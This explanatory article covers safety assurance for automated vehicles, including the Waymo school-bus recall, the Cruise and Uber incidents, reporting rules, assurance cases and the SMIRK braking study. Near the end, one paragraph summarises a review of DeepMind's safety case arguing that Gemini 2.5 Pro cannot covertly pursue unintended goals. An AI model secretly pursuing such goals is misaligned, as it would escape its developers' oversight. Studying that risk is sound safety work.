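Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September 2025. It identified the cause in October, updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It attributes 12 citations to the behaviour and reports no collisions. NHTSA opened its first investigation in October, after a case in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were then covering about 2 million miles (3.2 million km) a week. At that rate, they drove about 26 million km between the first known event and the end of the update.

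The violations continued, and CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's school district recorded its 20th citation of the school year on 1 December. It also reports that, according to the district, Waymo refused to stop operating while pupils were boarding and leaving buses. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) puts the count at 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January 2026.

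At least one of the later violations happened differently. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a car in Austin that stopped for a bus on 12 January. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

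Here the car had detected a possible reason to stay still, but the human check failed. Tests of the driving software alone would not have revealed this failure. Waymo would have needed to show its remote workers recordings of buses with active signals and count the wrong answers, including in scenes where other vehicles pass the bus, as four human drivers did before the Waymo car and another did after it.

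On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall remedy was adequate. The agency says most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo completed the update. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The NTSB investigation was already under way, and neither agency had announced a final finding by late November.

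The later incidents refute the broad claim that the updated cars would stay behind a stopped school bus, which is what matters for the safety of children getting off. They don't prove that the update failed to fix the specific interaction Waymo described, since they may have had other causes, like the wrong answer from Michigan.

### The Cruise car that moved with a person beneath it

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. She survived with serious injuries.

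After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the vehicle still or pulled it over, depending on the kind of collision it had detected. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the software had located the pedestrian incorrectly and classified a frontal collision as a side impact. The software therefore selected the pull-over manoeuvre. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs, but the software did not track them as part of a person.

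The developers had listed collisions after which the car should not move, but the software did not detect that this was one of them. The error mattered because a single classification was enough to permit movement. A safer design would require separate evidence that nobody was under or touching the car. If that evidence was unclear, the car would wait for help. It would sometimes block traffic or an ambulance after a harmless bump, so developers would also have to measure how often it waited unnecessarily.

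Cruise changed the software and recalled 950 cars in November 2023. In its recall report, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. Even at the higher rate, a fleet would have about a 60 per cent chance of covering that distance without such a collision. Engineers could test the condition much sooner on a track by placing a dummy beneath a stationary car, reproducing the sensor signals of a collision, and checking that the car stayed still.

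### The Uber car that waited to brake

Efforts to prevent false activation can cause a system to fail to act when it should. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her previous movements each time the classification changed. It therefore failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

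The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 69 km/h. Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause hard braking, so it had programmed the software to wait one second before responding. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. But the operator had been looking at her phone, and the car gave no warning until the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

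At 69 km/h, the car would travel about 23 m during the 1.2-second pause. If it had braked at 7 m/s² over that distance, it would have reached the pedestrian at about 25 km/h instead of 63 km/h. It would also have arrived about half a second later, when she might have been out of its path. This calculation ignores the short time brakes take to build up force, so it gives only a rough estimate of the pause's effect.

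Two kinds of failure therefore combined. The developers had not accounted for people who cross the road away from a crossing, and they had deliberately delayed the response to an emergency that the software did detect. A test with a moving pedestrian dummy could have exposed both failures. Uber's false-alarm rate could not have done so, because the delay made that rate look better. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency brake while its own system was driving, so the human operator was the only remaining safeguard.

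### What the vehicles record

Because manufacturers can't upload every camera image from every car, most cars save a short record when something unusual happens, such as hard braking or airbag deployment. The car either stores the record until a technician reads it or sends it over a mobile connection.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter to Daimler about the truck investigation, shows the kind of data an investigator needs. For each stored braking event, NHTSA asks for the speed at the start and end, the duration, the strongest braking commanded, and which system commanded it. It also asks for the location and road features, such as a "construction plate". If many trucks braked at the same coordinates with no obstacle there, engineers could visit the place and look for a cause.

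In the letter, the investigators also ask for evidence from before the trucks went on sale, including requirements on the false-positive rate, hazard analyses and records of how Daimler tried to reduce false activations. This lets them compare the failures in use with the ones the developers expected. But the public may not learn the result. When American Honda answered similar questions, it filed its incident data and complaint records as confidential.

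Event records tell developers about software that already controls the brakes. To test new software before it has this control, they can run it silently in the background, often called shadow mode:

1. The car sends the same sensor data to the active software and to the new version, whose commands do not reach the brakes.
2. The car records each moment when the new version would have braked.
3. The developers check whether the driver braked, steered away or continued safely.

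If the driver passes the place without reacting and hits nothing, the new version's command to brake was almost certainly false. This is often clearer evidence than a record of actual braking, because the braking may have prevented a collision. Tesla described such a method in 2016 for radar-based braking. If several cars passed a stationary object safely, Tesla could add the location to a list of places where its cars would ignore that object. Such a list can prevent repeated braking at an overhead sign, but it could become dangerous if a lorry later stops beneath the sign.

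Silent running also gives developers many trials. The fleet of a million cars in the earlier example would reach 30 million encounters in about five weeks, though many of these would involve the same objects and so would not be independent.

The method works less well once the new software would have changed the situation. If the silent version would have stopped for a bus but the active version drove on, the later images come from beyond the bus and can't show how long the silent version would have waited. The reverse arrangement would have been useful for Waymo's fault. While the old software kept the car still, a silent copy of the August release would have recorded its plan to drive away.

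### What manufacturers must report

US law requires manufacturers to notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect, even if the first failure happened much earlier. Waymo filed its recall more than three weeks after it had updated every affected car, because its safety board did not decide on a recall until December. Manufacturers must also send NHTSA regular summaries of complaints, warranty claims and claims about injuries and deaths.

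In 2021, NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that involved automated driving or level 2 driver assistance. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, so a company cannot omit one because the system switched itself off just before impact. These reports prompted the investigation in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which examined whether a runtime monitor in Tesla vehicles had created a hazard by failing to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

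The order covers crashes, so a car that brakes for a shadow and continues safely does not have to be reported. Automatic emergency braking on its own is also outside the order because it does not provide continuous driver assistance. NHTSA learned of the Tesla braking problem from owners, and cameras recorded many of the school-bus violations. School Transportation News reports that Austin had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses.

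Mandatory reports also depend on what the company includes. Cruise left the dragging out of its initial crash reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. If the reports had never mentioned the dragging, the collision would have looked like a failure to avoid someone thrown in front of the car, and the evidence would not have included the car's mistaken decision to move.

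### From reports to a rate

To support a probabilistic claim, developers need to know how many failures happened and how many times the condition arose. They cannot reliably get either number from complaints.

In the three investigations where both counts are public, the manufacturer had received between about 4 and 22 times as many reports as the regulator. Because this ratio varies, a regulator can't correct for the difference with one multiplier, and neither count includes problems that drivers never reported. Publicity also affects the counts. NHTSA found that complaints about Tesla rose around the time of news coverage, a recall and the opening of its investigation.

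Selective reporting also affects estimates of harm. Of the 347 truck reports, 24 allege a crash, or about one in 14. If drivers report every crash but only one in 100 harmless activations, the true proportion of activations involving a crash would be about one in 1,350. Developers who used the proportion from complaints in an ISO 21448 calculation would greatly overestimate the danger of each brake activation.

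The Tesla reports support a stronger conclusion. None of the 25,900 reports involved a crash, so if the events are independent, the zero-failure bound puts the crash rate below about one in 8,600 reported events. Drivers are more likely to report a crash than a scare, so underreporting probably makes this bound too cautious. The bound applies only to these cars and this kind of braking, and a heavy truck that stops completely in a traffic lane creates a different risk.

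The number of encounters is often harder to find than the number of failures. According to Blad, Waymo told a local news station in January 2026 that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. The 12 citations in Waymo's recall report span about seven weeks. That is about one citation per 1,200 encounters if there were 2,000 encounters a week, or about one per 5,000 if there were 9,000. These rates are rough because "encounters" may include buses without active signals, and a violation may go uncited if the bus has no camera.

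Software updates make the history harder to use as evidence. The decline in Tesla complaints suggests that the cars improved, but it covers several software versions, and some owners may have stopped using cruise control or stopped complaining. To measure an update's effect, a manufacturer needs the distance driven with each version, the number of encounters with each condition, and a consistent method of counting failures.

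Manufacturers can limit the harm by releasing an update to a small part of the fleet first. If 10,000 of the million cars received it, they would meet the harmless conditions about 58,000 times in a week. If the cars logged every activation and none was false, the developers could rule out a false-activation rate above about one in 19,000 encounters, assuming the encounters were independent. They would still be testing on the public, but a fault would reach 10,000 cars instead of a million. A week in July would not cover icy roads or a low winter sun, so they would need to keep watching after the wider release.

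## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case combines track tests, statistics, proofs, monitors and fleet records into one argument. Developers start with a claim about the whole system and divide that claim into smaller ones until a piece of evidence can support each directly. They also explain why the smaller claims, if true, establish the larger one.

Developers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a separate shape for each role. Part of a diagram for an emergency brake could contain these elements:

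| Element in GSN | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | The brake fires at no more than one steel plate in 10,000 |
| Context | One car model with one software version, on public roads |
| Strategy | Argue separately for dry and wet plates, by day and by night |
| Smaller goal | On wet nights, the brake fires at no more than one plate in 1,000 |
| Solution (evidence) | 3,000 runs over wet plates at night without a false activation |
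| Assumption | The plates on the track resemble those on real roads |

Both the logic and the numbers in an assurance case must be consistent. If 5 per cent of plates are wet and seen at night, a rate of one in 1,000 on wet nights adds one in 20,000 to the overall rate. That is half of what the main goal allows, so all the other conditions together may add only another one in 20,000. With a diagram, a reviewer can see where this calculation belongs and can find and challenge the assumption about the plates on the track. The diagram does not ensure that anyone has done the calculation.

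### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York adapted this approach to learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages and supplies a template for the argument in each. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes automatically to avoid hitting pedestrians. The team published the complete safety case, the software and 185 GB of data.

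| Stage | What the developers argue | Evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component's safety requirements fit the system and its surroundings | Hazard analysis; descriptions of the car, the roads and the component |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits on the network preserve the intent of those requirements | Limits on misses and false detections; a formal review |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Simulated images in three separate sets; automated checks |
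| 4. Training | The type of model and its settings suit the task | A development log; internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its requirements on data that its developers have not used | Tests by engineers from another company |
| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold once the network is part of the system | Simulated drives; a log of known errors |

Developers can use tests, formal proof or both for verification, but they must justify the combination. The method covers only the learned component. It starts from the safety requirements of the whole system and assumes they are correct, so developers need a separate argument for the hazard analysis behind them.

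### SMIRK's requirements and data

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. If the image part does not, SMIRK rejects the detection and leaves the driver in control. The operational design domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

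SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" rules out missed activations, and the "only if" rules out false ones, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They consider both potentially fatal but judge a missed activation easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver has almost no chance to counteract ghost braking.

The "only if" part becomes weaker when the developers turn it into a requirement on the component, because the component must reject only those false positives that do not resemble the training data. The requirement does not cover a life-size photograph of a person on a roadside board, which does resemble the training data. It also does not cover a real pedestrian who is about to stop at the edge of the road. The network correctly detects the pedestrian, but the radar software wrongly predicts a collision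 because it models people as moving at a constant speed. That error falls under the safety case for the rest of the car, not the one for the learned component.

Borg and colleagues also set numerical limits. The component may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 m and miss a pedestrian in at most 7 per cent of images within 50 m. It must locate pedestrians to within 50 cm of their true position.

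All the images come from a simulator. The researchers placed eight simulated people in 616 scenarios each, varying their speed, direction and distance. They used five plain shapes, in 20 scenarios each, to represent everything that is not a pedestrian. The developers trained the networks on three of the people and a cylinder, and used two other people, a sphere and a cone for internal tests. They reserved a woman in business clothes, a child, a male road worker, a cube and a pyramid for verification.

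### What the tests found

On the verification images, the network produced too many false detections by itself, but the out-of-distribution check brought them well below the limit:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

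With the check switched on, SMIRK fails its written requirement that 99 per cent of sequences contain no more than one miss. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row of the table meets only the 3 per cent limit used in the results.

The average rate of false detections also understates how often the network mistook other objects for pedestrians. In the internal tests, it produced 444 false detections in 105,588 images within 80 m, or 0.42 per cent, but about 96 per cent of those images contained a pedestrian. In the roughly 4,100 images without one, the network reported a pedestrian about one time in ten, mostly because of the cones. This higher rate is the relevant one for a claim that SMIRK will not brake for other objects. The check rejected all of these false detections.

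The check also rejected real people, raising the number of misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. One type of pedestrian, the road worker, accounts for about 2,550 of the 2,762 additional misses, probably because nobody in the training data wore work clothes. If he appears in a third of the close images, SMIRK missed him in about 9 per cent of them, above the 7 per cent limit that it meets on average. Another requirement is that SMIRK identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. In the internal tests, where both people wore ordinary clothes, the check added only about 20 misses, so the developers could not have found this problem without the separate verification data.

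The researchers also tested the whole system in simulated drives. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenes with a pedestrian on a collision course and in none of the 13 scenes with a plain shape. It gave the same results when they repeated the scenes with small random changes. Even if the 26 runs with shapes were independent, they would rule out only false-activation rates above about 11 per cent. The road worker appeared in eight of the runs with pedestrians. If the check cancelled the braking for 9 per cent of road workers, SMIRK would have a 47 per cent chance of passing all eight.

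In two of the 25 scenes, the car braked but still hit the pedestrian. In one of these, a woman ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car slowed only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s. If the car had braked at 9 m/s² from the start of the scene, it would have stopped just before reaching her. The radar may have signalled the danger late, but the published results give only the delay between the radar's signal and the braking, which was zero.

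### SMIRK's admitted gaps and later work

Borg and colleagues discuss many of SMIRK's weaknesses. The most important for a claim of non-action is that the simulator contains only what somebody adds to it. A camera on a real road records signs, animals, bins and shadows, while SMIRK's data contain only five shapes. All five have the same simple radar signature, so the tests provide almost no evidence about steel plates or guardrails. The researchers switched the check off for objects closer than 10 m because it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at that range. They also warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

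Recording responsibility was also difficult. The industrial partners were reluctant to be named on anything that might imply liability, so the project removed most of the records of who had contributed what. This was understandable in research, but a manufacturer could not do the same, because a regulator needs to know who is answerable for each part of a safety case.

SMIRK is now mainly useful as a worked example, since it predates the final version of ISO 21448 and the publication of ISO/PAS 8800. Researchers have since extended the York method to reinforcement learning, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) demonstrates the extension on a delivery vehicle. The method's stages are harder to separate in reinforcement learning because the reward function that developers write for the training stage affects which situations the vehicle explores, and therefore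 what data it learns from. The next step is to train a physical robot in simulation and produce evidence that the results carry over to the real world.

### What counts as enough

The York method does not set an acceptable level of risk. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking it from an existing system, a standard, or the views of experts and users. The source matters because a system can meet its requirement and still cause too many deaths. This could happen with SMIRK, whose requirement to identify pedestrians with 93 per cent accuracy comes from an example in the York guidance. The researchers then checked that SMIRK could achieve it. Pai started with a tolerable number of failures per flight and worked out what the sign detector had to achieve, so a system that meets his limit is acceptably safe if his assumptions hold.

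Comparing a system with human performance is complicated because people vary. In one of the guidance's medical examples, researchers compared a model that refers patients with eye disease against eight specialists, who did not all perform equally well. The comparison can also hide new kinds of harm. Suppose an emergency brake prevents 1,000 collisions a year but causes 50 by braking for plates and shadows. Drivers do better with it than without it, but the people in those 50 collisions would probably have been safe in an ordinary car. Developers can address this by setting a separate limit for false activations, as ISO 21448 does in its braking example.

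British safety law instead requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Suppose a rear-facing sensor could soften false braking when another car is close behind. Fitting it to a million cars at $20 each would cost $20 million, and if it prevented 40 serious injuries, that would be $500,000 per injury. A manufacturer that only has to meet a fixed limit can leave the sensor out once the car meets that limit. Under British law, it must fit the sensor unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The same principle would have required SMIRK's developers to simulate more people in work clothes, because doing so would have cost very little.

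Developers also need more evidence when the possible harm is greater. ISO 26262 scales its requirements by integrity level, and aviation uses development assurance levels in the same way. The York guidance also scales how independent the testing should be. For a low-risk component, separate test data may be enough, but a more critical one may need testers from another team or organisation. An argument that is good enough for a parking aid may therefore be too weak for an automatic brake that can activate at motorway speed.

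### Who accepts the argument

In the United States, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA does not approve an automatic emergency braking system before sale, although it can test cars, investigate complaints and seek a recall. The federal standard for these systems includes two track tests for false activation but does not require a safety case, so the manufacturer decides how much further evidence is enough. If it judges badly, its customers will probably be the first outsiders to notice. The manufacturer can choose to follow ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600, but both are voluntary.

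Under the UN rules, a national authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Once Regulation No. 185 is in force, approval will include an assessment of the safety case for automated driving. In aviation, the FAA or EASA has to approve a design before it enters service, and developers usually agree with the authority in advance on what evidence they will provide.

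Hodge and colleagues point out that industries vary widely in how they decide whether a system is safe enough. An authority that approves products in advance can demand more evidence before anyone is at risk. But the applicant writes most of the documents, so the authority needs staff who know enough about neural networks to find what is missing. The road-worker problem appears in SMIRK's published results, but readers will find it only if they compare the misses for each type of pedestrian.

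### How different kinds of evidence combine

Engineers can combine a proof over measured variables with statistics about the sensors. Take the ACAS Xu proof that allows a margin for sensor errors. Let C be a head-on encounter, A the forbidden advice, "clear of conflict", and E an error beyond the margin. The proof rules out A unless E occurs, so

$$P(A \mid C) \le P(E \mid C)$$

If the engineers record 3,000 independent head-on encounters without a sensor error that exceeds the margin used in the proof, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the network gives the forbidden advice in at most one such encounter in 1,000. This combined claim is weaker than the proof, which allows no exceptions. To lower the bound to one in ten million, the engineers would need better evidence about the sensors. A stronger solver would not change the result. They could also prove the property for a wider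 margin, which sensor errors would exceed less often. But if the margin is too wide, it will include encounters in which "clear of conflict" is the right advice, and the proof will fail.

A guard can also reduce what developers must show about the network. The York guidance allows less demanding requirements for a learned component if conventional components provide redundancy. If a conventional cap limits braking to 0.2 g unless another sensor confirms an obstacle, the network can mistake a plate for a car without breaching the 0.25 g limit. The developers then need strong evidence for the cap and for that sensor. SMIRK's check is less helpful because it is also a neural network, trained on the same three people. The check allows the main network to make more mistakes about cones, but the developers then have to show that it accepts every kind of pedestrian.

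Evidence from the field can contradict evidence gathered before release. Suppose developers claim that their tests cover every condition that affects the brake, and owners then report that it fires in the shadows of bridges, a condition nobody tested. One confirmed report refutes that claim, however many tests the car has passed.

A single report of a false activation does not refute a claim about how often they occur. A limit of one in ten million encounters still allows 30 a year across the fleet of a million cars. But if three occur in the first 3 million encounters, the claim is in serious doubt, because a brake that met the limit would have less than a 0.4 per cent chance of producing three or more. The developers should then look for a condition they missed rather than wait for the average to improve.

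### Defeaters and retraining

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of an assurance case. Some defeaters, such as a report that the brake fired at a plate, suggest that a claim is false. Others, such as the discovery that all 3,000 test runs used the same plate, suggest that the evidence does not support the claim. The brake may still be safe in the second situation, but the developers no longer have good grounds for saying so.

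Developers can respond to a defeater by providing new evidence, changing the system or narrowing the claim. They can also accept the remaining risk, but they should then estimate it and record who accepted it. For SMIRK, narrowing the claim to exclude road workers would make the safety case more accurate but the brake less useful. The better solution is to retrain the check with images of people in work clothes. But if the developers use the road worker for this, they can no longer use him for independent verification. They have already used all eight people from the simulator, so they would need to find or create new ones.

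Retraining also affects other parts of the safety case:

| Evidence | After the network is retrained |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Still valid if the use of the system has not changed |
| Test scenes and recordings | Still usable, unless the developers have trained on them |
| Results of track and road tests | Apply to the old network |
| Formal proof | Engineers must run the solver on the new weights |
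| Detection threshold | Developers must choose it again |
| Share of errors that a monitor catches | Developers must measure it again |
| A conventional cap on braking | Still valid |

The York guidance requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, including the tests of the integrated system. Developers can reduce this work by automating tests and relying more on conventional parts whose evidence remains valid after retraining. Conditions of use can also change without an update, so Hodge and colleagues recommend that a system keep checking during operation that it meets its safety requirements, and log any violation that would invalidate the safety case.

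### Criticisms of assurance cases

Critics argue that a safety case can become paperwork that nobody uses to make decisions. For example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod had a safety case when it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that preparing the safety case had become a box-ticking exercise, weakened by a general assumption that the aircraft was already safe. Defenders reply that this was a failure to use the method properly, and that a checklist would have been just as easy to complete without thought. That is true, but companies have a commercial reason to finish a safety case quickly. A reviewer can ask what the developers changed because of the safety case. If they changed nothing, they may have written it after making all the important decisions.

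Confirmation bias is another problem, because people arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. SMIRK's developers reduced this risk by assigning verification to engineers who had not built the network. This produced useful data, but those engineers belonged to the same project and concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. Reviewers can counter the bias by trying to argue that the system is unsafe. For an emergency brake, they could start from a rear-end collision and work backwards through every way a false activation might have caused it.

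*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, applies this approach to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, and compares its safety case with practice in aviation, cars and other safety-critical industries. Google DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, because this would require exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation, and the model had performed poorly in tests of these abilities. The six reviewers found no definition of severe harm, no clear description of the system or where Google would use it, and no published hazard analysis. Using the severity, exposure and controllability ratings from ISO 26262, they judged that the case needed a high level of rigour. They also challenged the premise about stealth by citing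 the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers without any concealment. They thought the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities in real use, and that no set of product tests would be enough without evidence about the developer's processes and organisation. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument but could not tell whether it had influenced a decision to deploy the model. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field as a whole.

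Safety cases rarely state how confident a reader should be in the main claim. Suppose an argument depends on ten claims, and the developers are 95 per cent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent. If nobody knows how the claims are related, the cautious method is to add the ten 5 per cent doubts together, which leaves a confidence of at least 50 per cent.

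Many safety engineers reply that such figures give a false impression of precision, because nobody can measure the probability that a hazard analysis is complete. They prefer to find and strengthen the weakest steps. Even a rough calculation can help with this. Suppose a proof and a set of tests support the same claim, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that both are misleading is 1 per cent. But if both rely on an assumption about sensor accuracy that has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, further proofs and tests that rely on it cannot reduce the doubt below 5 per cent. The developers would do better to spend the money on testing the sensor.
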